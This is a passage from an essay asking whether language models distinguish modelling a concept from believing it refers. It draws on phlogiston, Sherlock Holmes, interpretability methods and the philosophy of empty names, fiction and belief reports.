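# Do language models separate modelling a concept from believing it refers?

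## The question, and the terms it needs

A person can understand a word while believing that it refers to nothing. Historians of chemistry, for example, understand the word "phlogiston" but don't believe in the substance, which most eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from things as they burned. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also write fluently about phlogiston and Sherlock Holmes. Whether they too separate using a word from believing that it refers to something is partly a philosophical question and partly an experimental one.

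Suppose a student lowers a glass jar over a lit candle and asks a historian what a phlogiston theorist would have said about it. The historian can answer at once that the candle contains phlogiston, that burning drives it into the air of the jar, and that the flame dies when the air can hold no more. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, an annotated collection of historic chemistry papers, gives the same account. If the student asks about a mouse in the jar, the historian can say that it would have suffocated, because breathing also loads the air with phlogiston, and that a green plant would slowly have made the air good again by drawing the phlogiston out. Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman and one of the theory's last defenders, published all of this in 1775.

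The historian can also work out what a theorist should say about something new. In August 1774 Priestley heated mercuric oxide with a burning lens and collected a gas, now known as oxygen, in which a candle burned with "a remarkably vigorous flame". According to the phlogiston theory, such a gas must hold unusually little phlogiston and so have room for more. After some months of confusion, Priestley drew that conclusion and called the gas dephlogisticated air.

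She believes none of it. If you ask her why she thinks the candle went out, she will talk about oxygen. If you offer her a bet on whether a piece of metal gets heavier or lighter after long heating in the open air, she will bet on heavier, because the metal takes up oxygen, even though it has lost part of its substance according to the phlogiston theory.

This doesn't require two centuries of hindsight. Antoine Lavoisier, whose work on oxygen displaced phlogiston theory, did it while the theory was still current. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* also reprints the memoir on combustion that he read to the French Academy in September 1777. In it, he grants that the hypothesis of Georg Ernst Stahl, who gave phlogiston theory its usual form, explains burning very nicely if one supposes phlogiston in everything that burns. He then objects that its supporters argue in a circle. They say that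 bodies burn because they contain phlogiston, and their proof that bodies contain it is that they burn. Yet the same memoir relies throughout on a "matter of fire", a subtle fluid that Lavoisier thought air released as heat and light during burning, and which doesn't exist either. He could reason expertly with both ideas, but continued to believe only in the matter of fire.

It helps to have separate names for things that usually go together. Modelling a concept means being able to use a term and predict how others use it, including the inferences they draw with it. Referential belief means treating the term as referring to something in the actual world. Saying that the term refers is different from believing it, since people say things they do not believe. A museum guide dressed as Priestley can announce that a jar is full of phlogiston without believing it. A convinced phlogiston theorist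 might have kept quiet for fear of losing his job. A schoolboy in 1760 who trusted his teacher may have believed in phlogiston while barely understanding the theory.

"Phlogiston" is an empty name, meaning that it refers to nothing real. Philosophers disagree about how such names can mean anything, but ordinary speakers can still use them to say true things. "Priestley thought that phlogiston fouls the air" is true, and a speaker can say it without believing in phlogiston.

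### Learning from fact, fiction and error

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers run the network over a huge amount of text and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 if the network gave the right token a one in two chance and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The penalty is calculated the same way whether or not the text is true, so sentences from a physics textbook, a fantasy novel and a crank's website all count equally.

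The text contains plenty of each. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens by format. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the corpus, news articles 9.0%, comment sections and discussion forums 8.3%, Wikipedia-style knowledge articles 3.6%, spam and advertising 2.2%, and creative writing 1.9%. Developers often add books, which raises the share of fiction. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, report that OpenAI's first GPT, from 2018, was trained on some seven thousand novels. They also cite a 2023 count in which about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA were fiction.

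The network gets no labels showing which is which, though style offers many clues. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, scored about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open corpus of more than 3 trillion tokens, for features of storytelling. Posts from Reddit and old books from Project Gutenberg both scored high on telling events from a character's perspective and low on placing them in time. Wikipedia had the opposite profile. But people on Reddit often write about their own lives, so a storytelling style is a poor guide to whether the people and things in a text exist. This matters for experiments because a signal inside a model that seems to mark unreal things may only mark storytelling.

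If a page of Priestley breaks off in the middle of a sentence about a mouse in a jar, a network that has learned how phlogiston theorists reason will give the next words a higher probability than one that has learned only modern chemistry. Training favours the better predictor, even though phlogiston does not exist. The same applies to invented people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a short story that a pretrained Claude model completed. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. They argue that the network has to model what each character believes and wants in order to write this.

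Prediction also rewards getting the world right, since a great deal of text is by people who are describing it accurately. A good predictor of modern encyclopedias will produce the sentence that phlogiston does not exist. When the historian denies that phlogiston exists, she is giving her own view, while her talk of saturated air describes somebody else's. It is harder to take a model at its word, because a network that has learned to continue every kind of text may only be predicting what modern writers say, as it also predicts what Priestley said. We would expect a correct answer to "Does phlogiston exist?" both from a model that separates modelling a concept from believing it refers and from one that merely has a good model of present-day opinion.

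### Looking inside a model, and changing it

Researchers therefore study a model's internal computation as well as its answers. A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer revises that list based on the tokens before it. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The model computes them afresh for each text, while its weights stay the same.

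A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. To build one for "real or not", they might run the model on thousands of sentences about real and fictional things, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weighted sum of them that is high for the real things and low for the fictional ones. They then test the probe on sentences not used in the fitting. A high score shows that the activations contain accessible information that separates the two groups, but this may only be something that correlates with being real, such as how common a word is. *Conditional probing* (2021) addresses this problem by measuring how much the activations add to a baseline. If the baseline already included word frequency, a probe that only recovered word frequency would show no gain.

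A probe that picks out "true" statements in general could be detecting truth according to the text rather than truth about the world. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses probes to test whether activations encode the situation a text describes, for instance that a certain chest is now empty. Each proposition counts as true, false or undecided according to the text so far, whether or not a real chest exists. Claims about phlogiston can be true in this sense in Priestley's writing, as can claims about Holmes in Conan Doyle's.

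Steering goes further and alters the activations while the model runs, typically by adding a fixed list of numbers at some layer, to see how the output changes. The weights stay the same. Marks and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Templeton and colleagues, who had found patterns of activation that were strong in text where people are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When they injected one of these patterns into a chatbot's activations, its replies took on that trait.

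Finetuning is further training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. Developers use it to turn a pretrained network into an assistant, and they also reward replies that people rate as helpful or accurate. Finetuning can teach a model facts as well as a style of reply. In an experiment reported by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When later told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though none of the finetuning examples had shown anyone doing so.

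### What "believes" means here

This report uses "believes" in a modest working sense. A model believes something if it has a state that guides its answers, inferences and actions across contexts as that belief would. For example, a model that believes there is no phlogiston will say that phlogiston does not exist when asked, leave it out when explaining a house fire, and not try to order it when working as a laboratory assistant.

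Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used decisions under uncertainty to test whether models have such states about anything. In one of their three settings, each case was a patient's record, and the model had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. They put 16 different requests to a model about each of 500 cases. Some asked for a probability, some asked for a decision about screening, and others offered a bet at stated odds. From one group of answers they inferred a degree of belief for each case, then used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, it ranked the remaining answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. The results were similar for a party game of hidden roles and for forecasts of social science experiments. These findings support taking the working sense of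 belief literally, but they concern uncertain facts about particular cases and leave open how a model treats the existence of a kind of thing.

Whether such a state is really a belief is disputed. According to interpretationism, a philosophical view, a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour well, and nothing more is required. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether that view is right. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that belief requires more. Tracks in the snow carry information about deer, but the snow has no beliefs. Even a state that represents the world need not be a belief, because beliefs have a particular standard of correctness. If I imagine that I am head chef at a French restaurant, my imagining is not defective because it is false, but a belief would be. They argue that the states of a pretrained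 network are held only to the standard of predicting the training text, so a false picture of the world would not be a defect if it helped with that prediction. Hofweber and colleagues think that finetuning can change this when it rewards truthfulness, so a chatbot might have beliefs even though the network it came from had none.

I find the argument about standards of correctness stronger against the pretrained network than against the finished product, but what follows doesn't depend on resolving it. An experimenter can test whether a model handles "phlogiston" and "oxygen" differently in the relevant respects without deciding what to call the difference.

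### Four tests of separation

For the reason given above, a model's answers alone are too weak to show that it separates modelling a concept from believing that the concept refers. Passing four tests together would be considerably stronger evidence, though a model might pass some and fail others.

One test is separate readout, meaning that researchers should be able to recover from the activations how a term works in its users' reasoning and, independently, whether the model treats the term as referring to anything. "Phlogiston" and "oxygen" make a good pair for this test because both come with a rich theory of burning, but only "oxygen" refers. A model fails if the best available probe for whether it treats a term as referring actually detects something else, such as how old-fashioned or rare the word is.

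Another test is independent change, meaning that skill at modelling a theory and belief in it can each change without the other. The historian can read another thousand pages of Stahl and get better at predicting him without coming to believe him. If she did come to believe him, she would still know how the theory goes. A model fails this test if training it on more phlogiston chemistry is enough to make it blame phlogiston for a house fire. Such results can be hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states. They think the training made the model treat the speaker as more likely to be from the nineteenth century. If so, the training changed the model's picture of the speaker, possibly without changing its picture of the country.

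The test of causal effect is whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. Harding's criteria for representation, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, require that the system use the information in a pattern of activations to perform its task. Steering is the obvious way to check this. Pushing the activations for "phlogiston" towards "real" should change what the model recommends and predicts, but not its account of what Priestley would infer. A model fails if the push changes neither, or if it disrupts both.

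Finally, the separation should transfer to new contexts, meaning names the researchers did not use to build the probe, other kinds of text, and other speakers. The historian does not begin to believe in phlogiston because she is reading a novel about Priestley or has spent an hour with an enthusiast. A model fails if it treats phlogiston as unreal in encyclopedia sentences but as real twenty messages into a conversation with someone who believes in it.

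## How philosophers explain talk about things that do not exist

Phlogiston was an honest mistake. Sherlock Holmes is an invention, and most of Arthur Conan Doyle's readers know it, yet they go on saying things about Holmes that seem true. Philosophers have therefore studied empty names largely through fiction. Three sentences bring out the difficulty:

- Holmes lives in Baker Street.
- Holmes is more famous than any real detective.
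- Holmes does not exist.

"Napoleon died on St Helena" is true because the name picks out a man and that man died there. "Holmes" picks out no man, so it is hard to see what could make it true that Holmes lived on Baker Street or that he is famous. It is even harder to explain how "Holmes does not exist" could be true. If a name must pick something out before anyone can use it to say anything, then a person who denies that Holmes exists either says something false, because the name picks something out, or fails to say anything, because it doesn't.

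The right answer can also depend on who is asking, even when the facts and the words are nearly the same. *Telling the Tale* (2020) gives the example of "Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street". On a general knowledge test, the correct answer is "true". But if a naive tourist near the Underground station asks whether it is true that Holmes lived there, the right answer is no, because Holmes was a fictional character.

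### Names with nobody behind them

The German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. "Scott" and "the author of *Waverley*" refer to the same man but differ in sense, which is why it can be news that Scott wrote the book. An empty name has a sense but no reference. Frege's example was a sentence about Odysseus being put ashore at Ithaca while fast asleep. Readers understand the sentence, but Frege held that a sentence's truth depends on what its parts refer to, so if there was no Odysseus, the sentence is neither true nor false.

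On Frege's account, a sentence containing a name that refers to nothing is neither true nor false. This is tolerable for "Holmes lives on Baker Street", since people who enjoy the stories don't take it as a claim about a real address. In an 1897 passage that Kripke quotes, Frege calls the names in a play "mock proper names" and says that a logician can ignore them as a physicist ignores stage thunder. The result is much less tolerable for "Holmes is more famous than any real detective", because someone who says this is making a serious claim and could support it with a survey. Frege had a better way to handle "Holmes does not exist". He took existence to be a property of concepts rather than of individuals, so "there are no unicorns" says that nothing falls under the concept *unicorn*. "Holmes does not exist" can be true in the same way, provided that some concept can stand in for the name.

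Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, argued that a phrase such as "the present King of France" has no meaning by itself, although whole sentences containing it do. "The King of France is bald" means that there is exactly one King of France and that he is bald. Russell treated names from myth and fiction the same way, replacing "Apollo" with the meaning a classical dictionary gives, such as "the sun-god".

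To treat Holmes in the same way, let *H* stand for being a detective who did the things that Conan Doyle relates of Holmes. "Holmes does not exist" then has this form:

¬∃x (Hx ∧ ∀y (Hy → y = x))

In words, it is false that there is something which is *H* and with which anything that is *H* is identical. No part of the formula refers to Holmes, so the denial can be true without picking him out first. If *B* stands for living in Baker Street, the sentence about his address becomes:

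∃x (Hx ∧ ∀y (Hy → y = x) ∧ Bx)

This is false, because nothing is *H*. The sentence about fame is false for the same reason.

Russell noticed that negation makes such sentences ambiguous. "Holmes does not live in Baker Street" is false if it means that there is exactly one such detective and he lives elsewhere, but true if it means only that the second formula is false. Russell said that the description has a primary occurrence in the false reading and a secondary occurrence, inside the negation, in the true one. Without this distinction, he pointed out, the King of France would seem to be neither bald nor not bald. Secondary occurrence also helps with the quiz. "In the stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street" can be true because the description sits inside "in the stories". But there is no story in which Holmes is more famous than any real detective, so the sentence about fame stays false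 unless someone finds another paraphrase.

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson replied to Russell in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, he agreed that "The King of France is bald" is meaningful even though France has no king, but denied that this tells us much about the job of the phrase "the King of France". He held that people, rather than expressions, refer to things, and that they do so by using expressions on particular occasions. A speaker in 1700 could have used "the King of France" to refer to Louis XIV, while a speaker today can use it with the same meaning and refer to nobody.

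*Strawson on Referring* describes Strawson's view that attributing a property to something presupposes that the speaker has already succeeded in referring to it. To presuppose something is to take it for granted without asserting it. Someone who says the King of France is bald takes it for granted that there is a king, and so does someone who says he is not bald or asks whether he is. If there is no king, the question of whether either statement is true does not arise.

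Strawson's account fits the tourist's question well, because the useful reply corrects the assumption behind the question rather than the address. It does not explain the claim that Holmes is famous, where "Holmes" fails to refer just as it does in the sentence about Baker Street. It also makes it look impossible to deny that Holmes exists, since the speaker would have to presuppose his existence and so contradict himself. A follower of Strawson has to make an exception for statements of existence and say that the name does not have its usual function in them. Strawson also later accepted that context matters. "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the King of France" sounds plainly false, apparently because it is about the exhibition, which exists and had no such visitor.

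In *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities*, a 1973 talk, Saul Kripke objects to explaining names by descriptions. He argues that a person can exist without fitting the description people associate with his name, and that the description can fit somebody else. If Moses had stayed out of religion and politics, for example, he would still have existed but done none of the deeds in the Bible. Kripke also cites a biblical scholar who held that Jonah actually existed but that the surviving stories about him are false. Kripke thinks this view makes sense because a chain of speakers leads from our use of "Jonah" back to the man himself, however much legend they added.

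With Holmes the failure runs in the other direction. Suppose that by a bizarre accident one Victorian detective, unknown to Conan Doyle, did everything in the stories. Then exactly one thing is *H*, and on Russell's analysis Holmes exists. Kripke says that he doesn't. The stories are not about that detective, and the usual notice that any resemblance to real people is coincidental would be correct. If the man sued for invasion of privacy, he could not win merely by showing that the stories were true of him. (Someone later told Kripke that English libel law might be kinder to such a plaintiff. He did not check, since his point was about reference rather than law.)

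The argument is persuasive, and it means that a reader who knows everything in the stories, and everything about who fits them, still needs to know where the name came from.

### What a fictional character might be

None of these accounts easily explains how Holmes can be famous. Another approach is to find something for "Holmes" to refer to. Alexius Meinong, an Austrian contemporary of Frege, thought that some objects have properties even though they have no being of any kind. The golden mountain, for example, is golden and a mountain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictional Entities* (2018), readers of Meinong apply this to characters by saying that Holmes has the properties the stories give him but does not exist. All three sentences can then be true much as they stand. On this view, if Conan Doyle never settled which hand Holmes favours, Holmes is not right-handed,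 left-handed or ambidextrous, although he does have the property of being one of the three.

Russell thought Meinong's view had absurd consequences. If an object has whatever properties we use to describe it, then the existent King of France both exists and doesn't exist, and the round square is both round and not round. Later followers of Meinong have tried to block such results, but they still have to say which descriptions give an object its properties.

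Possibilists instead place Holmes in other possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might have been. "Holmes does not exist" is true because he is not in our world, and he lives in Baker Street in the worlds where the stories are fact. Kripke objected that too many possible detectives fit the stories. They have different parents in different worlds, for example, and nothing Conan Doyle wrote settles which of them is Holmes. Possibilists also have trouble with comparisons between Holmes and real people. They can grant that we think and talk about Holmes a great deal in our world, and so perhaps that he is famous here, but "Holmes is cleverer than any real detective" has to mean that he is possibly cleverer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody would read "Stalin was crueler than any other actual dictator" as a remark about how cruel Stalin might have been.

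In lectures given in 1973 and published forty years later as *Reference and Existence*, Kripke proposed that a fictional character is an abstract thing that an author creates by writing. It has no body, but it is real in the way that a novel or a law is real. Peter van Inwagen reached a similar view by looking at how critics talk. They say, for instance, that some characters in nineteenth-century novels are described in more physical detail than any character in an eighteenth-century novel, and if that is literally true, then there are fictional characters.

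This finally gives a good account of Holmes's fame, because the character exists and more people have heard of it than of any actual detective. The claim that Holmes lives in Baker Street is harder to explain, because abstract things do not live anywhere. Van Inwagen distinguishes the properties a character has from those a story ascribes to it. Holmes has the property of being Conan Doyle's most famous creation, while Conan Doyle ascribes to him the property of living in Baker Street.

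Supporters disagree about when a name like "Holmes" refers to the character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Abstract Objects*, Kripke and van Inwagen think it does so only when people are talking about the fiction. Amie Thomasson thinks every use of the name refers to an abstract artefact, which depends on concrete things for its existence. Both versions have trouble with the sentence "Holmes does not exist", which is false if "Holmes" refers to a character and the character exists. Most people who say it seem to mean that there is no such person, which is true. But on Kripke's view the name refers to nobody when it is used for a person, so he still has to explain what they are saying, which was the original puzzle.

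Critics also find the creation of characters mysterious, since it is hard to say whether Holmes came into being with a note, a draft or a publication. Sainsbury (2020), in *Fictional Names*, argues that we can introduce a name and keep using it even if it refers to nothing, and that this makes fiction possible. Sanson (2016), in *Frivolous Fictions*, wants to say both that Holmes does not exist and that he is a fictional character, and offers a way to paraphrase talk of characters without implying that there are any. If either is right, we can say everything useful about characters without supposing that they are part of the world. The two sides disagree about what exists, but both accept that a competent reader can tell a remark about a character from a remark about a real person.

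### Pretending, and playing along

Fiction also raises the question of what Conan Doyle was doing when he wrote that "Holmes and I sat, upon a raw and foggy night" by the fire. John Searle argued in 1975 that he was pretending to assert it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) reports that Searle rejected the idea of a special act of storytelling because he thought such an act would give words a different meaning in fiction. On his account, the words keep their usual meaning, but the author only goes through the motions of asserting them. The author therefore isn't committed to their truth in the usual way, and isn't lying, because there is no intention to deceive.

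Kripke similarly said that it is part of the pretence that "Sherlock Holmes" is an ordinary name and refers to a man. Searle added that Conan Doyle, by pretending to refer to a detective, created a character to whom the rest of us can seriously refer. So only Conan Doyle's own sentences are pretended assertions. The other three are serious assertions: the sentence about fame is about the character, the quiz answer is about what happens in the stories, and the denial is about the real world.

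The account of fiction as pretended assertion has some difficult cases. Searle himself thought that Tolstoy meant the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, on happy and unhappy families, seriously. Pretended assertion also occurs outside fiction, in mimicry and irony. A larger problem is that the account doesn't cover what a story leaves unstated. Philosophers use the example of Holmes's liver, which they assume no story mentions. If so, Conan Doyle never pretended to assert that Holmes has a liver, yet a reader who concluded that he doesn't have one would have misunderstood what kind of story this is.

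In a 1990 book, Kendall Walton attributed the pretence to the audience instead of the author. He compared a novel to a prop in a children's game. If the children agree that tree stumps are bears, then a stump behind a bush makes it true in the game that a bear is hiding there, even if nobody has noticed the stump. On his account, a proposition is true in the game if the props and rules mean that the players ought to imagine it, whether or not they do. Likewise, a proposition is true in a novel if and only if readers who play along ought to imagine it.

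On this account, a reader who says that Holmes lives in Baker Street is usually speaking within the game. Someone who says that Holmes doesn't exist is speaking outside it and rejecting the pretence that the name refers. The sentence about fame needs a different, less official game, in which players may compare characters with real people. This explanation seems strained, because the speaker appears to be reporting a fact about the public.

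On Walton's account, it is true in the stories that Holmes has a liver, because readers may draw on more than the text. Walton considers two rules for what they may add. Under the Reality Principle, something is true in the fiction if it would have been true had everything the work makes plain been true. Under the Mutual Belief Principle, something is true in the fiction if the society that produced the work openly believed that it would have been true in those circumstances. Holmes has a liver under both principles, since a man who solved crimes in London would have had one, and the Victorians believed this too. Walton regards both principles as rules of thumb and doubts that any single principle covers how readers actually proceed.

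### What is true in a story

Lewis (1978) gives the most exact treatment in *Truth in Fiction*. He argues that "Holmes lives in Baker Street" is often short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street". The added phrase is an operator, which turns a sentence into a new one that can be true when the original is false. The quizmaster means the sentence with the operator but leaves it unspoken, while the tourist means the sentence without it. It is hard to say when a sentence with the operator is true. We can't simply combine the text with all the real facts and see what follows, because one of those facts is that no such detective lived in London.

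Lewis used possible worlds, and in particular worlds where someone tells the story as known fact instead of making it up. He gave two analyses, which in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy come to this, for any story that could be fact:

- **Analysis 1.** "In fiction *F*, *p*" is true if and only if some world where someone tells *F* as known fact and *p* is true differs less from our world, on balance, than does any world where someone tells *F* as known fact and *p* is not true.
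- **Analysis 2.** "In fiction *F*, *p*" is true if and only if the same comparison favours *p* when we measure from each of the "collective belief worlds" of the community where *F* originated, instead of from our world.

A community's collective belief worlds are the worlds in which all its overt beliefs are true. A belief is overt if nearly everyone in the community holds it, nearly everyone thinks the others hold it, and so on.

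Both analyses make it true in the stories that Holmes has a liver. Among the worlds where a Dr Watson tells these stories and knows them to be true, there are some where Holmes has a liver and others where he lives without one. The worlds where he has no liver depart from ours in a way the stories give no reason for, so Analysis 1 makes it true that he has one. Analysis 2 agrees because Victorians overtly believed that people have livers. Neither analysis settles whether his liver is of average size, because some worlds where it is and some where it isn't are equally close.

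Analysis 1, however, counts too much as true in a story. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, then Analysis 1 makes this true in the Holmes stories, although nobody has ever known it. A better-known case comes from "The Speckled Band", in which Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by way of a bell-rope. Many readers take the snake to be a Russell's viper. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) reproduces the zoological objection that this viper is not a constrictor and so cannot move in the way needed to climb a rope. By Analysis 1, Holmes got it wrong, or the case remains open. One could accept this, since Lewis observed that Conan Doyle never quite confirms the solution, but it seems unfair to fault Holmes over a fact that neither his author nor most readers knew. Under Analysis 2, Holmes was right, because the general public did not overtly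 believe that such snakes cannot climb ropes.

Analysis 2 has problems too. Victorian England was overtly theistic, so by Analysis 2 God exists in every Victorian novel that doesn't address the question. It also implies that women are markedly inferior to men in many novels whose authors never say so. Genre is a further problem for both analyses. Readers assume that zombies stumble even when an ordinary zombie story never describes how they move, and neither zoology nor public belief about the real world explains why. Lewis later proposed that truths can carry over from other stories.

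Lewis also had an answer to Kripke's coincidence. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (Lewis, 1983), he counts the telling as part of the story. Even if someone happened to do the deeds in the story, Conan Doyle would still not be passing on knowledge of them.

The operator helps less with the other two sentences. Holmes exists in the stories, so the denial has to be read without the operator, and Lewis still has to explain what the name contributes on its own. The sentence about fame also has to be read without the operator, because it concerns Holmes's fame among Conan Doyle's readers. Lewis recommended the operator only for some kinds of talk about fiction.

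Impossible stories are harder for the theory to handle. Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's only war wound in the shoulder in one story and in the leg in another. No possible world fits both descriptions, so there is no world where someone tells the complete stories as known fact. Under Lewis's original definition, everything is true in such a fiction, so Holmes would both have a liver and not have one. To avoid this, Lewis divided an inconsistent fiction into consistent versions or fragments. At first he counted as true only what is true in all of them, which gives Watson a wound but does not settle where it is. In the postscripts he preferred to count what is true in at least one. It is then true that the wound is in the shoulder, and true that it is in the leg, but not true that Watson has a wound in both.

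Under this later method, a reader cannot always combine claims that are each true in the story, whereas in ordinary reasoning anyone who accepts two claims can accept them together. The method also fails for stories that depend on a contradiction. Graham Priest wrote one about a box that is empty and not empty at once, and no consistent fragment of the story includes that contradiction. Lewis thought we should not expect a useful notion of truth in such a fiction. Most philosophers who have discussed the matter disagree, since readers of Priest's story seem to know what happens in it.

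Priest adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. Gregory Currie does without worlds. He holds that a claim is true in a story if an informed reader could reasonably infer that the story's fictional author, its imagined teller, believes it. People do believe impossible things, so this account works for a teller who thinks that seven and five do not make twelve. It is less convincing for a teller who believes that a box is both empty and not empty, and it fails for a story in which everything is true. Walton's account handles contradictions most easily, because the rules of a game can require players to imagine each of two incompatible things without requiring them to imagine both at once.

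### What a reader has to keep track of

Each approach suggests a different way of keeping track of information about things that do not exist. None of these philosophers was offering a theory of how minds store information, and an account of what a sentence means can be correct without describing what happens in the mind of someone who understands it. But any person or machine that handles fiction well has to keep track of equivalent information in some way.

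One possible explanation is that readers attach a label, called a story operator, to each claim. The reader stores "lives in Baker Street" as true in the Holmes stories, adds unstated claims, such as that Holmes has a liver, and keeps the label when thinking about London. Labels also work for mistaken theories, since claims about phlogiston can be labelled "according to Stahl". They can also be nested. Lewis discusses a song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, an old stockman who boasts of ever greater feats until he is "duke of every blasted thing". Within the song, Dave is a liar who is a duke only in his lies. A system that lost the outer label would believe that the boastful stockman existed, and one that lost the inner label would think that his boasts were true in the song.

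If the reader works by pretence, she does not need to label each claim. She treats the story as if it were fact, reasons within it as usual, and stops when the game of pretence is over. She has to keep track of whether she is playing, and which game. This explains well why the quizmaster and the passer-by who meets the tourist can give different answers to the same words. She goes wrong if she keeps playing when someone has asked a serious question. Ugly Dave is a problem for this account too, because Lewis admitted that he could not explain how pretending to be a man who is pretending to tell the truth differs from pretending to be a man who is really telling it. The account fits phlogiston less well, because Priestley was not pretending, although a historian can pretend to be Priestley. Psychologists also have evidence about how people keep a pretence separate from what they believe.

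If Holmes is an abstract object, a reader has one mental file under his name, which records that he is a character. The file has two lists. One contains what is true of the character, such as that Conan Doyle created him, and the other contains what the stories ascribe to him, such as an address. A reader who mixed the lists would conclude that a novelist created a man of flesh and blood. A reader who agrees with Sainsbury that there are no such abstract objects can keep the same file, with a note that the name refers to nothing.

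Kripke's coincidence adds to all three the requirement that a system track where a name came from when deciding whether it refers. Suppose a historian of Victorian London finds a real detective who matches the stories in every detail but whom Conan Doyle had never heard of. A system that only looked for someone who fits the description would wrongly conclude that Holmes existed.

These possibilities are compatible, and the three sentences suggest that a good reader combines them. An operator or a pretence can explain the sentence about Baker Street, while the one about fame is easier to explain with a file on the character. The possibilities differ in where to look for the information that Holmes is unreal. With an operator, it is attached to the individual claim, with a pretence to the whole stretch of talk, and with a file to the name. Information attached to the name would still be there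 when "Holmes" appeared in a sentence unrelated to any story.

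## Reporting a belief, supposing it and holding it

A historian who says that Priestley thought phlogiston fouls the air is making a serious report of his belief, not telling a story or playing along with one. People routinely report the beliefs of neighbours and politicians in the same way, and philosophers have worked out in some detail what such a report commits the speaker to.

### Who says that there is a spy

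"Ralph believes that someone is a spy" has two meanings. Ralph may merely think that there are spies, as most of us do, or there may be a particular person whom he suspects. The American philosopher Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, separated the two meanings by moving one symbol:

- Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)
- ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

A belief report is de dicto when ∃x ("there is something, x, such that") is inside the belief, and it then gives the belief in the believer's own terms. For example, a reporter can say that Ralph thinks there is a spy without agreeing that there is one. If ∃x comes before the belief, the report is de re, or about an actual thing. The reporter is then asserting that a certain person exists and that Ralph thinks he is a spy.

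The same move shows how a historian can report Priestley's belief in phlogiston without sharing it. "Priestley believes that ∃x (x is phlogiston ∧ x fouls the air)" is true, but "∃x (x is phlogiston ∧ Priestley believes that x fouls the air)" is false because nothing is phlogiston, and anyone who asserts it repeats Priestley's mistake.

The de re form is harder to make sense of than it looks. In Quine's example, Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and believes he is a spy. Ralph also remembers once seeing Bernard J. Ortcutt, a pillar of the community, at the beach, and would sincerely deny that Ortcutt is a spy. Ralph doesn't know that they are the same man. "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" is true, but it becomes false if we replace "the man in the brown hat" with "the man at the beach", although both phrases refer to Ortcutt.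 Quine called such contexts referentially opaque. The x in the de re formula is supposed to stand for the man himself, however anyone describes him, but it appears in a clause where changing the description can change whether the report is true.

Quine's remedy was to take the man out of the clause. He replaced the relation between Ralph and a whole proposition with a relation between Ralph, an attribute and a man:

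∃x (Ralph believes being a spy of x)

On this account, Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy and also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy. He isn't contradicting himself, because he doesn't believe of anyone that they both are and are not a spy.

Quine thought that we can generally infer from "Ralph believes that the man at the beach is not a spy" that Ralph believes this *of* the man at the beach. The inference fails when a name refers to nothing. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier believed that a planet called Vulcan circled the sun inside the orbit of Mercury, but there was no such planet for him to believe this of. A "believes that" report has the same grammar whether or not the name refers, so a listener has to know already whether it does.

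Quine also pointed out that a man can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins. Neither term applies to anything, so the difference has to lie in the concepts. Someone who distinguished terms only by the things they apply to could not tell a believer in phlogiston from a believer in the planet Vulcan. Reporting beliefs about unreal things therefore requires a working model of each concept.

### Two men and one witch

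In 1967 the British philosopher Peter Geach found a report that fits neither form comfortably: Hob thinks that a witch has blighted Bob's mare, and Nob wonders whether the same witch killed Cob's sow. In *Mythical Mythology*, Alward (2024) borrows a story from the philosopher David Braun that shows how this could be true. A local newspaper reports that a witch called Meg is at work in the district. Hob and Nob both read it. Hob blames Meg for the mare, and Nob wonders whether she killed the sow. Neither has heard what the other thinks, and Meg does not exist.

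A de re reading begins "There is a witch whom Hob blames", which requires a real witch. Weakening it to "There is someone whom Hob takes for a witch" doesn't help, since neither man suspects any actual woman. On a de dicto reading, Nob wonders whether the witch who blighted Bob's mare killed Cob's sow, but Nob may never have thought about Bob's mare. The difficulty comes from the word "she", which gets its meaning from Hob's belief but appears in the report of what Nob wonders.

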